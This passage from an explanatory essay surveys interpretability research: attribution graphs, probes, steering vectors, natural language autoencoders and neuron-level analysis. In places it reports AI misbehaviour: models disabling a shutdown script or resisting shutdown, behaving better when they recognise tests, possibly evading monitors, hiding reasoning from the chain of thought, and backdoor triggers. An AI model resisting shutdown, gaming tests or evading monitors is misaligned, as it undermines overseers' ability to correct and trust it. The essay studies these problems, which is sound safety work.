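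The replacement is a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the best version picked the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, after the researchers excluded cases where the original was wrong or very confident. They therefore make a corrected version for each prompt they study, using the original's attention patterns and adding an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output. The corrected version matches the original exactly on that prompt.

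Holding the attention patterns fixed also makes the arithmetic simple. The input to each feature becomes a sum of contributions from earlier ones, and the contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

contribution = (activation of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*)

These contributions are the arrows of the graph. Its points, or nodes, are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs and the error terms. An error node has arrows going out but none coming in, so the explanation stops there.

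Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They put the sizes of the arrows into a table (a matrix) *A*, scaled so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. *A*² then gives the influence along paths of two steps, *A*³ along paths of three, and the total is

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. They keep the nodes with the most total influence on the output. This typically removes nine nodes in ten while losing about a fifth of the behaviour that the graph explains. What remains is often still hundreds of nodes, which the researchers label and sort into groups by hand.

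Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The graph suggests that Haiku works out the answer in steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-naming features favour "Austin". The graph also shows a direct route from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku may partly be relying on memory of a similar sentence.

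Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, but those for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model produced the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it produced something that wasn't a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, identified from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model produced "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, since a purely memorised answer should not have changed to the capital of California.

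Anthropic's researchers used the same method to study how Haiku completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line, although the researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme only when it reached the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In this case, people could have read part of the explanation before the action, as this view requires, but the researchers found such features in only about half the poems they investigated.

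### What an explanation costs

Lindsey and colleagues chose these cases because the method had worked on them. They estimated that it gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that analyzing a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort.

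If each attempt takes three hours, one in four succeeds, and failures take as long as successes, a satisfying explanation of a single output token takes about 12 hours. Making one attempt for every token in a 1,000-token answer would take 3,000 hours, or almost a year and a half of one person's full-time work. Nobody would need to examine every token, but the total gives a sense of how far the 2025 method was from covering everything a model might do.

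The failures were also unevenly spread. In one test, the researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. It correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced this choice to a feature that was active on the correct option, but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct. The important computation happened in the attention layers, and the method took their patterns as given. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

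Another failure is more worrying for anyone who wants to examine a model before release. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for malicious software written in scrambled letters, and it refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The transcoder was trained on ordinary text and did badly on something so unusual. A developer would particularly want to understand how a model responds to unusual inputs, because tests are most likely to have missed them. Lindsey and colleagues warned of "a very significant likelihood" that their method would overlook important computation in a safety audit.

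The effort required has probably fallen since then. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) let outsiders produce the graphs for popular models with public weights, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath describe replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that needs only one run of the model and no replacement for it. Automated agents can also do some of the labelling. But making the graphs easier to produce would only reduce the hours people spend, and some of the failures come from what the graphs leave out.

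### Amodei's goal for 2027

In his essay, published a month after these papers, Amodei set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years it would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, which he called an "MRI for AI". Neither would require full understanding of a network, just as a radiologist can find most tumours on a scan without knowing how the brain works.

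As of December 2026, the nearer goal looks unlikely to be met on time, unless "by 2027" means the end of that year and progress is rapid. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists the possibility that some misalignment appears only in particular contexts and is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a growing need to investigate unwanted behaviour that has already occurred, including attacks on real systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. This need would be smaller if developers could reliably find most problems beforehand, although models have also become more capable since Amodei set the goal.

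The Anthropic team once focused primarily on full understanding but has since shifted its priorities to work with more immediate uses, as has the Google DeepMind team that includes Nanda, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Amodei's position has also changed. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) describes Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, as "a real reversal". Amodei now seems less willing to rely on interpretability winning its race with model intelligence at the current pace.

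If the date were missed, developers would have released several generations of models in the meantime without the understanding that this view requires. The aim could still be possible, and Amodei's longer bet runs to between 2030 and 2035.

### What would have to be true

The largest gap is between explaining an output and predicting one. Researchers draw an attribution graph for a particular prompt and output, so even a graph drawn before release explains something the model has already done in the laboratory. To predict what the model will do with a new prompt, they need connections between features that hold across prompts.

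Ameisen and colleagues tried to find the general connections between features, but interference made this difficult. Because millions of features share the same activations, almost every feature has some connection to every other, including features that are never active together. The meaningless connections can be as large as the real ones. The researchers got a clear picture for two-digit addition, where they could examine every feature on every problem, but elsewhere they mostly found the general connections hard to understand. Progress in understanding these connections would support this view more than a larger collection of graphs would.

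Researchers would also have to account for what their descriptions leave out. When they removed the unexplained part of the addition network, its answers improved, which suggested that this part was noise. The largest transcoder for Haiku left a normalised reconstruction error of about 22%, and there is no similar reason to think that this remainder is noise. A partial description can show that a model is capable of some bad behaviour, but to show that the model will never behave that way, researchers would have to know that the missing part makes no difference.

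A complete description would also have to be usable. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that apparently only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe the mechanisms of the model they studied. Perhaps other models could read such a graph and answer people's questions about it, but developers would then need a way to check those answers before release.

Part of this view can be tested fairly directly. One group could study a new model's components while another, with the same time and computing power, tested only its behaviour. Both would then write down their predictions for situations neither had tried, including some chosen because earlier tests were likely to mislead. If the first group predicted much better, especially about rare and harmful behaviour, that would strongly support studying the components. If it did no better, full understanding before release might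 still be possible one day, but developers would have little reason to wait for it.

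## The view that partial understanding, testing and later investigation are enough

Many people who worry about the understanding delay would deal with it by combining partial understanding, tests before release and investigations of whatever still goes wrong, and they don't think anyone has to explain a whole network. Some interpretability researchers look inside a model only as far as a particular safety question requires. The philosopher Alex John London has argued that in medicine, thorough testing can take the place of an explanation. Others hold that nobody can predict every failure, so societies have to learn by investigating the ones that happen.

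A developer can act on all of these ideas at once, but the ideas differ in how they relate to Wiener's deadline. A researcher who answers a chosen question before release has met the deadline for that question. Someone who relies on a record of tests goes without the explanation and bets that harmful actions will be rare. An investigator accepts that the explanation will come after the action, so the first failure must be one that people notice and can recover from.

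### Two research teams change their aims

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave up its goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. Smith, Neel Nanda and six colleagues raised the objection "Aren't You Just Giving Up?" themselves, and answered that in a strictly technical sense they were. They still wanted advanced AI to go well, and thought this did not require a near-complete account of any network.

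The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future models, such as models that behave better when they recognise a test. Then they look for a proxy task, a task on present models that stands in for the problem and can show the researchers that they are wrong. For hidden goals, one group can train a goal into a model while another group tries to find it without being told what it is. A proxy can also mislead. Their example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on an easy benchmark but fail against real deception.

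The change came partly because models had become more interesting. By 2025 they showed behaviour that researchers had only theorised about, including evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Most existing interpretability methods worked poorly on such behaviour. An attribution graph explains one token, while an agent may write thousands, each chosen partly by chance, and read the results of its commands in between.

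The team was also disappointed with what the field had achieved, including its own work. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team's joint statement is milder, describing ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and leaving open that it may work with more time and money.

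Much of the disappointment concerned sparse autoencoders, which the team studied for most of 2024. At first the researchers measured progress by how well an autoencoder reproduced activations and how few directions it needed. They improved these scores but could not say how useful the improvements were. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week as the team's statement, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

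They learned more when they tried the method on practical tasks. They had expected a classifier built from a few nameable features to handle unfamiliar data better than one built on raw activations, but it mostly didn't. Trying to make models unlearn things gave similarly poor results. Nanda concludes that sparse autoencoders are good for suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but do worse than much simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. The team cites work by Nguyen and colleagues that is at least one partial exception, in which autoencoders made better detectors of personal information, though not on English-only text.

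These results count against a way of measuring progress more than against full understanding. Smith and colleagues agree that a perfect reconstruction of the activations would be fantastic, but think it highly unrealistic. They found that a somewhat better reconstruction did not reliably give them a more useful tool.

Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026, but Lindsey attributes it more to demand than to disappointment. The team now favours work that it expects to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One reason is that a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before or between its actions, may become less informative, and developers have relied on reading it. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its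 reasoning. OpenAI reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If less of the reasoning appears in the text, people will have to look at activations to follow it.

Two leading teams reached similar conclusions, which is some evidence for those conclusions, but the teams are not independent. The DeepMind researchers took their main example from Lindsey's group, and Lindsey commented on their draft. Both teams also work for companies that need help with the models they are about to release. Smith and colleagues deny that they changed course to prove their usefulness to Google, and note that people outside such companies had argued for much the same approach.

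### How much a question requires

A DeepMind study of shutdown suggests that people can sometimes answer a safety question with little understanding of the model. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems in a computer terminal and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them all. The model could disable the script that the shutdown depended on, and sometimes it did, even when the instructions included the words "please let us shut you down".

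The researchers read the model's chain of thought and found a more mundane explanation for what had looked like self-preservation. The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, could not do both, and sometimes put the problems first. To test this explanation, they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took absolute precedence, and the model then always complied.

The experiment gave the researchers good evidence on their question, whether apparently misaligned behaviour had a harmless cause, without their having to look at activations. It doesn't explain how Gemini weighs one instruction against another, and it doesn't settle the matter for other models. Palisade, a research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's researchers could not investigate this properly because they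 had no access to those models' weights.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research by whether its findings lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made. They argue that even partial insights can rule out hypotheses. This standard is hard for their own field to meet, because on a benchmark they cite, prompting and further training often steered language models better than interpretability methods did. DeepMind's team recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't look inside the model.

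### Probes and steering

When researchers following this approach do look inside, they often use tools much simpler than a dictionary of 30 million features. A probe is a simple classifier that reads an activation and estimates whether some property is present, for example whether a user is asking for help with a weapon. To build one, researchers collect activations from texts with the property and texts without it. A computer then finds one weight for each number in the activation, plus an offset, that best separate the two groups. A common kind of probe adds up the weighted numbers and the offset, as a unit in a neural network does, and turns this score into a probability:

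probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the probe has weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. The activation (3, 4) gets a score of 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. The activation (1, 2) gets a score of −1, which corresponds to 27%.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but a probe adds little computation because the model computes the activation anyway. A company can therefore run a probe on every conversation. The researchers need only know which property they want to detect and have good examples of it. The main weakness is that they must choose the property in advance, so a probe for weapons requests doesn't help against a danger that nobody has built a probe for. A high score may also come from something that merely accompanied the property in the examples, such as an angry tone.

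Steering changes an activation instead of reading it. Researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, record an activation *h* for each at the same layer, and subtract:

*v* = *h*(prompt A) − *h*(prompt B)

Much of what the prompts have in common cancels out. What remains is a steering vector, a direction that should lead from the idea in prompt B towards the idea in prompt A. While the model works on some other text, the researchers add a multiple of this direction to its activations:

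*h* → *h* + α*v*

A positive α pushes the model towards A, and a negative one pushes it towards B.

Anthropic used steering when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model misbehaved in 0% of the company's existing alignment tests, but it was much better than earlier models at recognising tests. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations for prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference while the model took the tests. According to Smith and colleagues, the rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%. The difference that worked best came from a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

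The case supports the view well, because steering made a broken test more informative without anyone having to explain how Sonnet recognised tests. The 8% is harder to interpret, because if the steering vector also contained concepts related to misbehaviour, it might have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of uncovering it. Smith and colleagues doubt this happened but say it is important to check. They also mention that several other vectors stopped the model from writing about being tested without making it more likely to attempt blackmail in a test scenario, so what a model writes about tests is not enough to show what the steering changed.

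### Turning an activation into words

Probes and steering vectors work best when someone already knows what to look for, but a natural language autoencoder can help when nobody does. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe training two language models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a text description, and the other is trained to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the text must carry much of the information in the activation.

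The activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor both begin as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt with an instruction to describe an activation. The researchers insert the activation, scaled by a constant, at one point in this prompt where the numbers for a token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the paragraphs, and a last learned step converts its own activation at the final token into a guess at the original activation.

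A plain copy of the model writes nonsense when used as the verbalizer, because it has never processed an activation from a later layer in place of a token. The researchers therefore give both models a warm start using text summaries. They cut ordinary texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. The summaries give the pair a readable style to start from, although they describe the text rather than the model's interpretation of it.

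In the main stage of training, the researchers drop the summaries and train both models to reduce the reconstruction loss:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. A pair that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect pair would score 1. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4. The finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error is still 20% to 40% of what guessing the average would give.

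The reconstructor can learn in the usual way, through small changes to its weights that bring its guess closer to the original. This doesn't work directly for the verbalizer because its output is a choice of words, and nobody can change a word by a tiny amount to see whether the loss falls. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead. It tries out descriptions, and training makes those with a higher reward more likely. The reward is the negative of the squared error.

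For models with public weights, the researchers had the verbalizer write a group of descriptions for each activation and compared them. Suppose four descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The average is 0.25, so training makes the description with the 0.20 error more likely and the one with the 0.30 error less likely, and has little effect on the other two.

The loss does not require the text to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code that only looks like English. The researchers try to prevent this with the warm start and a penalty that limits how far the verbalizer's writing can drift. They also checked for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that the information does not lie in the exact wording. The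 descriptions contain false statements, so the researchers read them for recurring themes, not details.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description to test whether it was related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 an opening line ending in "grab it", which Anthropic had earlier given to Haiku. The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break, before it had begun the second line, already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly.

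The researchers changed the rabbit in this description to a mouse, "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. They had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and took the difference:

Δ = *ĥ*(edited) − *ĥ*(original)

Errors that the reconstructor makes in both versions cancel out in this subtraction, which is an advantage over simply inserting the rebuilt activation. They then changed the model's real activation at the line break, and nowhere else:

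*h* → *h* + α‖*h*‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, so α sets the length of the push relative to the activation. If α is 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation.

When the steering was strong enough, the model no longer ended the line with "rabbit". The most common endings were "mouse" and "house", in roughly equal numbers, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit seems to have changed the word the model planned to end on without giving it a sensible new plan for the couplet.

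The word "mouse" also appeared in the edited description, so the push might have just made mouse-related words more likely. Another experiment makes this less plausible as a general explanation. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its background instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one token and steered the model with the difference. Steering this way made odd numbers more common than steering in a random direction did. The edit only changed how the description presented the reward, so the description had probably captured something that influenced the model's choice of number.

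Some critics think that this practical turn will leave people with less understanding. According to *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, methods that look inside a model take extra work, yet have to compete on results with methods that don't, so the ones that survive will be those that perform best on the task, whether or not they explain anything. The essay adds that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a natural language autoencoder's description. A commenter on the DeepMind statement asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories in advance. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental.

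Smith and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce more of the important breakthroughs, and they want part of the field to continue it. Their claim is about what an additional researcher should do now, which is easier to defend than a claim about the whole field. The critics may still be right that a field that rewards only quick results would gradually lose the people who could explain why its tools work.

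### A tested record in place of an explanation

London, of Carnegie Mellon University, argued for doing without explanations in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Some critics wanted hospitals to prefer systems that people could explain, even if opaque ones were more accurate. London answered with cases like aspirin's, such as lithium, which doctors have prescribed as a mood stabiliser for decades although it is still uncertain why it works. London thought that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, as it often is in medicine, explaining a result can matter less than producing it and verifying its accuracy.

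A convincing explanation can also be dangerous. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, which were a warning sign of sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers later ran a large trial, more than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo.

London's position is harder to defend in a case involving pneumonia. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat those at low risk at home. A neural network was the most accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) recounts that a readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. The pattern was in the data because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where they did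 well. Sending them home could have killed them. The researchers feared that the network had learned the same pattern or others like it, so they chose a less accurate model that they could read.

More tests of accuracy on the same kind of data would not have revealed the problem. A defender of London's view can reply that these were the wrong tests, because the network predicted who would die under the usual care, while the hospitals needed to know who would die if treated at home. A trial of the actual decision could have exposed the error, but it would have harmed some patients. Reading a simple model exposed the error without that harm.

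How much testing is enough depends partly on how often people use the system. If it fails with probability *p* on each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* tests is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The chance that a system with failure rate *p* passes *n* independent tests without a failure is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, people can be 95% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 cases. That may be good enough for a diagnostic tool that a doctor uses 20 times a day and checks each time. For a model that handles a million requests a day, it could still mean almost 1,000 failures daily. The calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet.

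### Learning from failures

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky doubted that people could foresee most of the dangers that matter. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he contrasted anticipation, which tries to predict and prevent dangers, with resilience, the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear. He argued that a society that puts too many resources into anticipation has fewer left to deal with what it failed to predict.

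The Comet, the first jet airliner, illustrates both the strength of this argument and the harm that relying on it can cause. Its maker, de Havilland, had tested a section of the cabin, which withstood many thousands of pressure cycles before the metal failed. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean after fewer than 1,300 flights, killing all 35 people on board. Investigators later placed a whole Comet in a tank of water and raised and lowered the cabin pressure until the metal tore from fatigue. The original test had misled engineers because they had first overloaded the same section to check its strength, which inadvertently made it more resistant to fatigue than a normal cabin. It is hard to imagine anyone listing that as a possible failure beforehand.

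Manufacturers changed how they designed and tested cabins, which made later passengers safer. But although people had detected the first failure at once, the airline resumed flights in March 1954, before anyone knew the cause. A second Comet broke up in April, during this understanding delay, with 21 people on board.

Later investigation also depends on what investigators can access. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, they had about 1,300 transcripts but, as Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, could not query the main model involved.

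### Situations nobody thought of

The main objection to this view is that tests sample only the situations that someone thought of. An extreme case is a backdoor, where someone trains a model to behave normally unless its input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so a tester who doesn't know it has almost no chance of finding it by trying inputs. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can audit for backdoors by testing behaviour alone, and argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability.

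Evaluation awareness makes the problem worse, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The strength of the Comet's cabin did not depend on whether engineers were watching.

People who hold the view mostly accept this and reply that no other method covers every situation either. Even the best tools for explaining a large network leave part of it out. They therefore think it is sensible to combine methods that miss different things. Smith and colleagues used to think that looking inside a model was inherently more rigorous than studying its behaviour, but they changed their minds because both can mislead. They would rather collect several kinds of evidence and try to prove their own explanations wrong.

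This reply is stronger than it may sound, because some of the methods don't require anyone to imagine the situation in advance. A probe can run on real conversations, including ones that no tester would have written. Steering can make an old test more informative without a new scenario. After an unforeseen failure, investigators can add the case to the tests for the next model.

Combining methods helps less if they miss the same behaviours. If tests and monitoring each miss one dangerous behaviour in ten, for unrelated reasons, only one in a hundred gets past both. But a model that is good at recognising tests may also be good at recognising monitors. In the worst case, monitoring would catch nothing that the tests had missed, and one in ten would still get through.

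The reply also depends on being able to recover from the first failure. Learning from mistakes is probably the best method people have when the mistakes are frequent, small and reversible, but after one that nobody can undo, there may be no next model to test. People who rely on this approach therefore have to prevent models from taking irreversible actions and be willing to stop using a model before they can explain what it did. After the second crash, the British authorities withdrew the Comet's permission to fly until investigators had found the cause. A developer can do the same with a model, though it would lose the model's income in the meantime.

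## How much of a large network people can read today

Explaining a network before its release depends on whether its parts make sense to people. If most of them do, a full explanation only takes enough work; otherwise it may be impossible however many people work on it, and developers will have to rely on tests and later investigation. Until recently, most researchers thought single neurons were a poor place to start. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives the usual reasons: one neuron can mix several meanings, a list of neurons comes with no stated threshold, and the readings did not carry over from one study to the next.

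In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had once helped make the case against neurons, argued in an essay that the field was wrong to give up on them, though he presented this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers don't need to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to untangle the first. That would help because, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out, the second network's features are only one possible way of dividing up the activations. Researchers who read neurons directly can also repeat the reading on a later version of the model and compare the results.

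### Cats, cars and dogs

The best-known evidence that neurons mix unrelated things came from a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it was responding to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the debate.

Cammarata has also changed his mind about a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector fed into a set of dog neurons. They thought this was superposition, with the network storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that nothing reads that combination. It was the only such circuit he ever saw, and he knows of no other published example.

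Researchers can easily reinterpret a neuron like this, but they can't easily tell whether the new interpretation is right, because almost any two things have something in common if a researcher looks for it afterwards. The V shape would be a convincing explanation if the neuron also responded to V shapes on things other than cats and cars, and stopped responding to cats when something covered the shape.

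Cammarata's retraining experiments are better evidence. When he and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements that other researchers had introduced to help deep layers learn. He now finds 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Because he added no neurons, a shortage of them can't have been the main reason the layer was hard to interpret.

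Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He found that the smallest networks had neurons for broader concepts, rather than the heavier superposition one would expect in networks with the least room. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. All these results depend on his judgement of what is easy to interpret, and image recognition is a much narrower task than anything people ask of a language model.

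### What counts as one job

Estimates for language models used to be very low. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. That year, Anthropic rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it.

For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model with public weights, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

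A pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation. The neurons in models like Qwen are a little more complicated than the units in the digit-reading network. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate *g* and a second sum *u*, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a fixed function:

activation = SiLU(*g*) × *u*, where SiLU(*g*) = *g* / (1 + e^(−*g*))

The function leaves a large positive gate almost unchanged and turns a large negative one into nearly zero. With *g* = 2 and *u* = 3, the activation is about 5.3. With *g* = 2 and *u* = −3, it is about −5.3. With *g* = −6 and *u* = 3, it is about −0.04, so the neuron is practically off. The neuron then multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, and adds the result to the vector that each layer passes to the next. A negative activation subtracts the output vector, so positive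 and negative activations push the model in opposite directions and may need separate descriptions.

Counting poles gives a somewhat higher percentage than counting neurons would. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one main job in only 81% of neurons.

The choice of threshold probably matters more. One neuron in Cammarata's essay responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, and more weakly to stories of other voyages or to steam engines and other technology of the time. Someone who looks only at the strong activations will say that the neuron has one job, but may count several related jobs after including the weak ones.

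Researchers can set the threshold as a share of the neuron's strongest activation or as a percentile of all its activations. Suppose that across 10,000 passages, the neuron's strongest activation is 10 and only one passage produces an activation above 5. A threshold of half the maximum would include only that passage, while a threshold at the top 1% would include 100, 99 of them with activations of 5 or less.

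Cammarata acknowledges this, and writes that the figure also varies with depth in the network and with what one views as "one thing". He doesn't think a single score is very important, but he included one because early reviewers felt unanchored without it. In smaller samples that he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging only by their strong activations.

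The change from 1.7% to 90% therefore can't be read as a measure of progress, because the models, the tools and the criterion all changed between the two estimates. *DUNE* (2026), which describes a method for splitting neurons into more specific subunits, also offers some evidence on the other side. It shows three neurons from a Gemma 3 model with 270 million parameters. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to passages on chemistry, biology and software, and the third to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. It is hard to see one main job in any of them, though three neurons that illustrate a method are not a fair sample, and the model is tiny by current standards.

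Part of the disagreement may come from looking only at what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John" to the output through its negative pole. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John.

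Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than that each neuron has only one function, since a neuron could contribute unrelated concepts on different occasions. It may be more useful for explaining a particular output, where only the neuron's contribution at that moment matters. Shone and Dunlap studied a different model in Anthropic's fellowship programme, which also makes it less likely that the result is specific to Goodfire.

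### How many neurons a model needs

Ignoring weak activations is reasonable only if the model can do without them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay. This mixture-of-experts model divides each layer's neurons into groups called experts and uses a router to choose a few experts for each token. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, rose by 2.9%.

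A 2.9% rise in loss is small. The loss is the average of −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the loss was 2, a typical *p* was e⁻², or 13.5%, and after the rise it would be 12.8%. But the average loss on ordinary text is a poor measure of rare behaviour. If a model needed weak activations for something it does once in a million tokens, removing them could change that behaviour completely without visibly affecting the loss.

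Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have either a single computational function or one that matters far more than the others. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they have several unrelated functions. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested these in several ways:

- A second model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
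- A model used the description to guess the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these guesses in place of the missing neuron repaired 73% of the damage from removing it, as a share of the damage that could be repaired.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised the collection should not lead to stronger activations than any in it. The 95% is less impressive than it sounds. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the predictions are wrong on 5% of the passages where it doesn't fire, there will be about 50 false alarms for every passage where it does.

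*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a small study by a pseudonymous group, suggests that the sparsity result varies across models. It measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token when loss was allowed to rise by the same 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed was still about twenty times as high.

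| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

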